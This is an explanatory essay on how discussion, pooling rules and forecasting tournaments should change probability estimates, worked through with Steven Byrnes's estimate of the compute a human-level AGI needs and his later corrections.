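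A single author can run the same check on a compute estimate. Byrnes could ask himself how likely 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s is to be enough and, on another day, without looking at his answer, how many FLOP/s would have a 75% chance of being enough. If his first answer was 75% and his second was 10¹⁵, his two estimates would differ by a factor of twelve with no new evidence to explain it. He would have to think about which one he believes, and the gap would give him some idea of how much an objection might change his estimate.

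## What discussion does to estimates

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly must have the same credence under two conditions, even if neither has revealed her evidence. They must have a *common prior*, meaning they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Their current credences must also be *common knowledge*, meaning each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

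Suppose Gita and Hugo both start at 50% on whether a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, and each reads a different study. Gita's results were three times as probable if the PC is enough, so she says 75%. Hugo's were three times as probable if it isn't, so he says 25%. Since each knows the other started at 50%, each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the new estimate alone. They then combine the evidence from both studies and return to 50%.

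The estimate they agree on may not lie between their original ones. If Hugo's study had also favoured the PC by 3 to 1, and was independent of Gita's, both would have said 75% and then moved to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. In more complicated cases, one exchange may not be enough to reach agreement. But John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such people eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised credences.

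People who disagree rarely meet these conditions. They may have different priors. If Gita began at 50% and Hugo at 10%, and both read the same study favouring the PC by 3 to 1, she would be at 75% and he at 25%. They agree about the evidence, so they have nothing left to exchange. People also have to trust each other's reasoning. If Hugo suspects that Gita has made a mistake, or is too stubborn to change her estimate, he can infer little from her 75% about what she has read.

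Aumann's theorem also assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, so an argument without new facts could never change their minds. People estimating brain compute plainly haven't done this. Carlsmith's alternative calculation, in which synapses need updating even when no spike arrives, uses no new measurement, but it could reasonably change the estimate of someone who hadn't thought of it. A lasting disagreement therefore shows that at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, but it doesn't show who is at fault.

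### Counting the same evidence twice

Gita and Hugo could move from 75% to 90% only because their studies were independent. If both had read the same study, they would have announced the same numbers but should have stayed at 75%. They can tell the two cases apart only by asking each other what their numbers are based on.

Objections can overlap in the same way, often only in part. Suppose two critics object to Byrnes's 75%, and each objection has a ratio of 1 to 2. Each combines a report that both critics rely on, with a ratio of 1 to 1.5, and the critic's own finding, with a ratio of 1 to 1.33. Counting the report once gives a combined ratio of 1 to (1.5 × 1.33 × 1.33), or about 1 to 2.67. His odds fall from 3:1 to 3:2.67, which is 53%. If he treated the objections as independent, he would count the report twice and fall too far, to 43%.

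The effect on a large group is severe. If n people make equally reliable estimates and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, five of the eight forecasters on a team predicting the price of computing power used faulty data. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the team's explanation that many forecasters had used only an outdated Wikipedia article, which the question had referred them to. As a result, they predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Taking the median couldn't correct the error, because most of the forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

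### Pooling rules

Suppose three people have finished arguing and give a claim 50%, 75% and 95%. In odds, these are 1:1, 3:1 and 19:1. There are several ways to combine them:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (50 + 75 + 95) / 3 | 73% |
| Median | the middle value | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of 1 × 3 × 19 = 3.85 | 79% |
| Product of odds | 1 × 3 × 19 = 57 | 98% |

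The product is right only if all three people started at 50% and then relied on entirely separate evidence. The other rules are compromises for when nobody can work out who knows what.

The geometric mean fits best with updating because it gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose all three people hear an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2. The geometric mean gives 66% in either order, while the plain average gives 61% if they update first and 58% if they pool first.

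The weakness of the geometric mean is that it gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims near-certainty. If the third person says 99.9% instead of 95%, the geometric mean jumps from 79% to 94%, while the plain average rises only to 75% and the median doesn't move. If one person says 100%, the geometric mean becomes 100% whatever the others say. The plain average is also easier to use for a whole distribution over FLOP/s, because the averaged probabilities of the ranges still add up to 100%.

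The Good Judgment Project found that its average forecasts were too close to 50%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that this happens partly because each forecaster stays nearer 50% when she lacks what the others know. Moving the average away from 50% corrects for this, but it would backfire with a group whose members had all read the same outdated article, because they would have no separate knowledge to combine.

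For a single claim about compute, the geometric mean is a reasonable default if everybody has given reasons and no estimate is extreme. The median is safer if somebody may be exaggerating.

### Experiments on groups

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed from the 1950s, aims to let people learn from one another without the pressures of a meeting. Panel members give their estimates privately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, sometimes including the reasons for the estimates, and the members revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median of the final answers.

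Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Five studies found Delphi panels more accurate than ordinary meetings, one found them less accurate, and two found a tie. Twelve studies found the panels more accurate than the average of people who had not interacted, two found them less accurate, and two found a tie. This is good evidence that the method helps, although many participants were students with no special knowledge of the questions. In Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment, people who received reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who received only statistics, but the changes they did make tended to be improvements.

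Seeing other people's numbers without their reasons can harm a group's estimates. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to six questions about geography and crime statistics. The students sat in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the average of the group's estimates, all twelve estimates, or nothing.

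When students saw the others' estimates, the range of answers narrowed, but the group got no closer to the truth. The true value was more often near the edge of the range or outside it, and the students became more confident. So when people commenting on an estimate converge on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their agreement is evidence only if they used information besides each other's estimates.

Simon Farrell replied in the same journal that individuals did benefit, because moving towards the average brought their answers closer to the truth. Both findings can be right. Someone who wants to improve her own estimate should look at other people's, but someone who wants to pool the estimates should collect them before anyone has seen the others'.

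Discussion in small groups can improve estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower (*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, 2018). People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original individual answers, and the average of only four groups' answers was more accurate than that of thousands of individuals.

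Two things probably explain the difference from Zurich. People around a table can explain where a number comes from, so the others can drop a bad guess instead of averaging it in. The groups also didn't hear one another, so their errors stayed fairly independent. But the questions had known answers, and a person who remembers one useful fact about a tower can settle much of the question, while nobody forecasting human-level AI has a fact like that.

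The Good Judgment Project tested discussion on real forecasts by randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in online teams. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were on average 23% more accurate. The project also grouped its best performers into elite teams, and these forecasters became about 50% more accurate the following year. Some of that improvement may have come from trying harder after the honour of being chosen. Team members could share news articles about each question, and they learned within months who had been right.

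### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The closest large test on distant questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts on various risks to humanity and 80 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years, though the evidence comes from geopolitical questions.

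*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then debated in separate groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everybody submitted individual forecasts again. The teams argued in writing and summarised their arguments for the organisers.

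Participants had a financial reason to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists rewards for arguments that convinced other participants, for correct forecasts of intermediate events, and for correct guesses about what the others would say. The last of these, *reciprocal scoring*, replaced ordinary scoring on questions about years after 2030. Hadshar notes a weakness of this method, which is that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts.

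Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months, neither AI experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues think the persistent disagreement would be puzzling if participants were updating as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will prove them wrong for decades.

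The tournament's format may be partly responsible. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten most of what he had read. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore better evidence about slow written debate than about discussion in general.

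Discussion didn't remove a simple inconsistency. In the closing survey, the experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100.

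### What the tournament predicted about compute

Three of the questions bear directly on when developers can afford a given amount of training compute. These are the superforecasters' median forecasts, as Hadshar reports or infers them:

| Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|
| FLOP that one dollar buys in 2024 | 7×10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of compute to halve, 2024–2050 | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 | $35 million |
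| Time for that cost to double, 2024–2050 | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for an image classifier, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years |

The research group Epoch soon published estimates that made several of these look too low. By 2023, it thought a dollar already bought more compute than the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. Part of the difference came from the obsolete price data. Epoch also estimated from past data that algorithmic progress had halved compute requirements every 0.75 years. Over six years, that rate cuts them by a factor of 256, compared with about 13 at the superforecasters' rate. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* finds that the tournament's ranges for spending and algorithmic progress don't overlap with Epoch's.

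The spending forecast was the worst. At the implied growth rate, the most expensive run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, so the 2024 figure was probably out of date while the participants were discussing it. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that both groups expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. She thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

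Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecast worse. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's post, noted that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after the debate, while the superforecasters rose only slightly.

The arguments for low forecasts prevailed, and they were plausible. Participants said that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. People with low forecasts multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while people with high forecasts asked how much a company or a government could afford if AI kept proving valuable. The low side could cite published figures, but the best evidence for the high side, the cost of GPT-4, was a company secret. Sharing facts improves a group's estimate only if the facts are representative,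 and the public facts in this case all described a period that was ending.

### How the tournament's questions came out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

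| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results all come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, would therefore be double counting. If the results amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

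Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Anyone who convenes a group to estimate future compute should work out the trend line first, then ask the group for specific reasons to depart from it.

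The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose views about the distant future to trust.

Feedback seems to have taught some people more than debate did. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH in June 2022. The actual score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score than the superforecasters did. He made new forecasts the following year, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Two results from one person are weak evidence, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports that machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating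 progress. It recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, because nobody can calibrate directly on forecasts of human-level AI.

### A structured debate about AI risk

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants, some worried about AI and others not, to find out why people disagree so much. Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried side gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the unworried side gave 0.12%.

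The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their minds. One of the best they found would narrow the 20-point gap between the worried and unworried sides by only about one percentage point, on average. The two sides agreed more about the long run. The worried side gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the unworried side gave 30%, counting great losses of population or well-being as well as extinction. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come, and events before 2030 may not provide much evidence about that.

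The odds rule helps explain why the cruxes were so weak. The worried side's odds were about 200 times the unworried side's. If both sides agree on the likelihood ratio of every new fact, they multiply their odds by the same numbers and stay a factor of 200 apart. Their percentages can come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near 0% or both near 100%. They can converge sooner only if at least one side concludes that it misjudged the earlier evidence or started from a bad prior.

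People who disagree about required compute can use the same exercise with less effort. Two authors could each write down how their credences would change if, say, an AI running on a single graphics card outperformed most engineers at a specified task by 2028. If neither author's credences would change much, the test is a poor use of their time. If only one author's would, the two interpret the evidence differently, and they can discuss that difference without waiting for the result.

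### The expert panel of 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025, uses repeated surveys instead of debate. The institute questions scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters about AI, and asks them to explain their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total.

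The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with AGI defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who holds both median views therefore gives AGI by 2050 a probability of about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, which is less than even odds.

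Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. A revision like this is reasonable if it responds to events they hadn't expected.

The estimates may not have moved far enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament erred in the same direction, so this evidence deserves some weight. But it doesn't imply a particular correction to an estimate of required compute. Better scores may come from more physical compute, algorithmic progress or training aimed at the tests, and only algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given performance.

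Readers have improved the panel's reports too. One question asked what share of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as if they were probabilities of the three scenarios, which can be very different from the expected vote shares. A person who is certain that "moderate" will win the vote, but expects 30% of panellists to choose "rapid", should answer 30% for "rapid" although she gives it no chance of winning. Readers could spot this mistake without knowing anything about AI in 2030. They pointed it out in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

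### Which comments should change an estimate

Discussion helps most when somebody supplies a fact the author lacked or exposes a mistake that other people can check. Consider three comments on an author's 75% for the gaming PC:

- "Your price list is two years old, and here is the current one." The author can check this in minutes and redo any calculation that used the old prices.
- "You've counted spikes, but synapses may need updating between spikes." This might be a structural error. The author can give the rival calculation a probability and work out the mixture, as in the earlier example of model doubt.
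- "I've worked on this for 20 years, and I'm 99% sure you're wrong." This contains neither a fact nor an argument, only the critic's confidence.

To update on the last comment, the author has to estimate how much more often critics like this one say such things when a claim is false than when it is true. That likelihood ratio, not the critic's 99%, determines how far the estimate should move. If such critics say this about 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 against the claim, and the author should drop from 75% to 67%. The critic's record on similar questions could justify a stronger ratio. If there is no such record, the author should ask for the reason behind the 99% and respond to that.

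## One estimate stated, discussed and corrected

Byrnes published his gaming PC estimate in January 2023 and has since added notes to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* about what critics told him and what he got wrong. Nobody can check the 75% yet, but the notes show how he handled the objections.

### The two claims and their conditions

Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one RTX 4090 gaming PC would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and 85% that a 2033 gaming PC could run one at no less than a fifth of that speed. Both estimates allow three years of improvement, assuming that many people are working on the problem and that the AGIs themselves give no appreciable help. Because he is really specifying an amount of research, Byrnes shortens the period in proportion if the AGIs do help, and lengthens it if the method is secret and only a few people are working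 on it.

For the 2033 machine, he also assumes that the chip industry carries on as usual and that nobody bombs the factories in Taiwan. Without these assumptions, the second number could be lower than the first. If a war left the PCs of 2033 more than five times slower than those of 2023, the older machine could succeed where the newer one failed, even though the newer one has an easier speed target.

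The two forecasts also imply something about how far off he expects to be if he is wrong. Suppose a 2033 graphics card is ten times as fast as the RTX 4090. At a fifth of human speed, it could run an AGI that needs 50 times the RTX 4090's compute, or about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, to run at full speed. If only arithmetic speed matters, Byrnes then gives a 75% chance that full speed takes 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s or less, a 10% chance that it takes between that and 4×10¹⁵, and a 15% chance that it takes more. So he thinks that if one RTX 4090 isn't enough, 50 of them probably aren't either.

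### From the brain to one graphics card

Byrnes treats the brain's compute as an upper bound on what an AGI needs. Some people expect AGI to need far less, because evolution put little pressure on humans to be good at writing code or inventing technology. Byrnes has limited sympathy for this view. He allows a reduction of perhaps a factor of two for leaving out functions such as smell, which an AI scientist doesn't need. Others expect AGI to need more compute than the brain for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers can't easily copy. Byrnes mostly rejects this view, since he thinks a small team could find the necessary tuning by trial and error.

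He then takes Carlsmith's estimate from counting spikes and lowers it in three places:

- **Synapses:** Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴, because he traced the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and treated every nerve cell like the best-connected kind.
- **Spikes per second at each synapse:** Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1. Byrnes thinks 0.1 is the better guess, but keeps some room and puts the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.
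- **FLOP per spike:** Carlsmith used 1 to 100. Byrnes is comfortable with 1. He cites a paper in which the branches of a nerve cell do little more than combine signals with "and" and "or", which would take much less than one FLOP per spike.

This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then divide by a large factor, "maybe a factor of 100", though he says he gives no justification for its size. He would divide because engineers who understood the brain's learning method could program it directly, without imitating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

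He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, and notes that the RTX 4090's 8.3×10¹³ is about the same. He calls the bound conservative because of the factor of 100, a safety margin that isn't included in the bound itself.

To see which changes matter, we can repeat the earlier calculation, again treating each range as a 90% interval with independent errors.

| Inputs | Median FLOP/s | Chance that one RTX 4090 is enough |
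|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's three ranges | 10¹⁵ | 7% |
| Byrnes's spike count, Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 3×10¹⁴ | 20% |
| Byrnes's spike count, 1 FLOP per spike | 3×10¹³ | 92% |
| Byrnes's spike count, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, divided by 100 | 3×10¹² | 98% |

Byrnes's corrections to the number of synapses and the spike rate are the best documented, but they only raise the chance from 7% to 20%. Nearly all the rest of the increase comes from his choice of 1 FLOP per spike or from the factor of 100. Either is enough on its own, but the two overlap because both depend on the idea that the brain uses many more physical events than its method of learning requires. A reader who rejects that idea has to drop both and return to 20%. A reader who gives it a 70% chance of being right gets 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 75%. Byrnes didn't calculate his number this way, but the calculation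 shows how much of the 75% depends on that one idea.

### How much an AGI has to remember

The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, a rate known as its *memory bandwidth*, so it can do about 80 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive. Whether the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data depends on how much an AGI has to store and how often it looks things up.

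Byrnes estimates the storage by comparison with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes (GB) with little loss, and that it would still hold 100 times as much general knowledge as any person. A person's general knowledge would then fit in about 1 GB. He thinks this kind of knowledge takes up about 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB, and he suspects even this rate is too high.

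The card has 24 GB of memory, so 10 GB of data fits, and the card could read all of that data 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought. People also seem not to use most of their memory at any moment. For example, if you need a hint before a painting reminds you of a drawing from school, your brain wasn't checking every memory for a match.

The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so this estimate oddly implies that each stores only a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes suggests that synapses also do calculations. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for that fact. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a program can store the method once and use it everywhere.

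### Much higher and much lower estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made far bolder claims than Byrnes. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought getting close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes found no written justification for this, but he doesn't think it matters much in practice, because if an RTX 4090 is enough to run AGI, the hardware is already too common to control.

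The Metaculus forecasters' median estimate was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, whereas Byrnes gave at most a 25% chance that an AGI would need more than 8.3×10¹³. In the Metaculus discussion, he found only one person with a specific argument for such high numbers, Anthony Aguirre, who would have been surprised if evolution hadn't brought nerve cells within a couple of orders of magnitude of the physical limit on the minimum energy needed for computing. With Carlsmith's ceiling of 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, that would put the brain near 7×10¹⁹. Byrnes replied that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike from one place to another, which isn't computation.

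He also suspected that some forecasters assumed there would be no important algorithmic progress before AGI. On that assumption, AGI would have to be a much larger version of existing systems.

Metaculus's easier test can't explain the gap by itself. Any system that can do von Neumann's work could presumably pass that test too, so the minimum compute for it can't be higher. The dates must be part of the explanation. If the first system to pass is a gigantic language model, and nobody finds a better method within the five years that Metaculus allowed, the answer is the compute that model needs after five years of tuning. Byrnes's three years start only when people know how to build something much more capable, which he is quite confident will take important new ideas. Both forecasts could therefore be right. We can't say how much of the gap the dates explain without knowing what kind of system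 the Metaculus forecasters had in mind.

### The doubts he listed

Byrnes asked himself what the most plausible reasons would be if he turned out to be wrong by three orders of magnitude or more. He lists them in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, roughly from most to least likely:

1. Researchers miss an important principle that the brain uses to save compute, make up for it with sheer scale, and still haven't found it a few years later.
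2. Something he hasn't thought of, whether or not other people have.
3. His memory argument is badly confused, and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.
4. People find a needlessly complicated method in which a small part does all the work, and nobody strips out the rest in time. He gives this little weight.
5. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing, is right that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

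The first and fourth doubts are about what engineers will achieve in three years, so even a perfect measurement of the brain's compute wouldn't settle them. He gave no probabilities for the separate items, which makes his later decisions harder to judge.

### Criticism of the draft

Cannell read the post before publication and, as Byrnes understood him, made two objections. The first was that an AGI that compressed its knowledge into 10 GB would need far more FLOP/s to use it. The second was that a language model can't plausibly hold 100 times as much knowledge as a person, since people are more capable.

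Byrnes answered the second objection by saying that people are better at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which doesn't require more stored facts. He answered the first by arguing that if the brain's bulky storage saved compute, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He put one learning step of GPT-3 at about 3×10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, at a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, uses about 3×10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, ten times as much. GPT-3 therefore seemed more efficient.

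His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. By the usual count of 6 FLOP per parameter, one learning step takes about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of three. If the cortex runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of his range, the brain is ahead by about a factor of three. The comparison is too rough to show that either is more efficient, but it is some evidence against Cannell's objection, which seems to require a large advantage for the brain. Byrnes also points out that his conclusion is stronger if the brain needs much less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

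He still had what he called vague lingering doubts, and he lowered his headline probabilities "a bit" before publishing. He doesn't give the draft figures. If the probability of the first claim had been 80% in the draft, lowering it to 75% would mean that he treated Cannell's criticism as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 4. That would be weak evidence against the claim, about as strong as learning that a critic one respects remains unconvinced.

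### Criticism after publication

One commenter agreed with Byrnes about the number of spikes but said he had misunderstood what a graphics card can do. The card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a full table for the cortex would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would still have to process them, which the commenter estimated would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Storing only the connections that exist avoids this, but the card then has to fetch about one byte for each operation. That takes 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 100 times the RTX 4090's bandwidth, so one brain would need about 100 cards.

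Byrnes's estimate of stored knowledge doesn't fully answer this, because the most compact way to store something is often slow to use. The commenter's example was a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in little space. The computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point, while a larger, well-organised table would give the answer in a few steps. Byrnes replied with his comparison between GPT-3 and the brain, but that comparison is of arithmetic, and the objection was about moving data. When GPT-3 produces one word at a time for a single user, the card has to read all the model's parameters for every word. Even if the model took up only 100 GB and fitted entirely on the card, the card could produce about ten words per second and would use about 4% of its arithmetic speed.

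An engineer who works on chips for running AI models directly estimated how much memory an AGI would need. He multiplied 68 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and allowed one byte per connection, which makes 68 terabytes, or the memory of about 2,800 RTX 4090s. He estimated that 960 data-centre cards would be enough, at a cost of perhaps $50 million. Byrnes objected that an AGI needn't store one number for every connection in the brain. Existing models already handle language, speech and images with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than that. The engineer conceded that an AGI probably wouldn't need exactly 68 terabytes, but still thought one RTX 4090 too small. He also suggested saving memory by dividing the AGI into specialised networks and loading only the ones needed for the current task.

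A researcher who writes as Davidad disputed the arithmetic instead. He thought each synapse needs the equivalent of about 1,000 FLOP per second, while Byrnes had assumed about one. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1,200 cards. His main reason was the complicated chemistry of learning, and he said his estimate would be much lower for a system that only used what it had already learned. That lower estimate doesn't help Byrnes much, because he believes a real AGI must keep learning while it runs. Davidad also warned that Carlsmith had interviewed him for the report on the brain, so treating their estimates as independent may count some of the same evidence twice.

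The critics who called for 100, 960 and 1,200 cards gave different reasons, so their agreement that one card is too few is stronger evidence than if they had all made the same argument. But all three start from what it would take to reproduce the brain's connections or the chemistry at its synapses. If Byrnes is right that engineers can write the same learning method in a form that suits the chip, all three estimates lose their basis.

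### The corrections of June 2024

Another commenter, Gunnar_Zarncke, reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte per book, that is 9 GB, nearly all of the 10 GB Byrnes had allowed for everything a person knows. Byrnes thought the text might take only 3 GB if compressed well. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows how much visual detail he stored with the words. In June 2024 Byrnes wrote that his 10 GB limit now felt shaky and that he was much more comfortable with 100 GB.

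Byrnes also admitted that he had confused how much useful information a memory holds with how much it could hold. A large model trained on a single word, for example, has enormous capacity but almost no knowledge. He had not understood why so much spare capacity would be useful. His new explanation was that a learner needs it to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, any of which might slowly gain enough evidence to be taken seriously. After training, most of that record is useless, and engineers can move the rest into a much smaller model.

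The headline estimates stayed at 75% and 85%. Byrnes said he had already left plenty of room for the change from 10 GB to 100 GB. That is less convincing than it sounds, because 10 GB fits on the card and 100 GB doesn't. At the new limit, about three-quarters of the AGI's knowledge would have to stay in the PC's main memory, which the card reads much more slowly. Even if the card could hold all 100 GB, it could read through it only 10 times per second, compared with 100 times for 10 GB.

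There are better reasons not to worry about Peek. Byrnes points out that most memories lie dormant, so the card might hold only the active ones and fetch the rest when needed. Peek's case also shows how much a brain can store, which may be far more than a scientist needs. Gunnar_Zarncke added that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had memorised.

### Was he right not to move?

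Byrnes gave a more interesting reason for not changing his numbers after the second correction. When he published, he already suspected that Cannell knew something he didn't, and he had lowered his numbers to allow for it. Once he understood the point about capacity, that vague suspicion became a specific worry about memory bandwidth, which he thought his numbers already accounted for.

This can be good reasoning. Suppose that in 2023 he gave a 30% chance that Cannell had found a real obstacle, and thought the gaming PC had a 40% chance of being enough with the obstacle and a 90% chance without it. His estimate would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90% = 75%. If he learns a year later what the obstacle would be and still thinks it is 30% likely to be real, his estimate is still 75%, and lowering it would count the same objection twice.

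But understanding a worry normally changes how likely it seems. Byrnes had gone from being confused by Cannell to agreeing that spare capacity matters for learning. If that alone had raised the chance of a real obstacle from 30% to 50%, his credence in the gaming PC would have dropped to 65%. To stay at 75%, he needed an equally strong counterargument. He guesses that the brain updates its unlikely hypotheses in fewer than 1% of the spikes that pass through synapses, and that for the rest an AGI could use a small store of things it actually believes. He also expects researchers to find ways around a shortage of bandwidth. If those replies are about as strong as the objection, his estimate should stay at 75%.

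But anybody can say "I had already allowed for that" about any objection. Byrnes never wrote down how many of his 25 points of doubt were for memory, so readers can't tell whether he made that allowance beforehand or invented it afterwards. If he had written in 2023 that 5 of the 25 were for memory and bandwidth, he would have had to say in 2024 whether 5 was still enough, and readers could have disputed that figure.

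His list has a similar problem. It allowed for mistakes he hadn't thought of, and he then found two. Finding them was a reason to suspect there were more, so unless he had expected to find about two, he couldn't just move points from the unknown mistakes to the known ones and leave the total unchanged.

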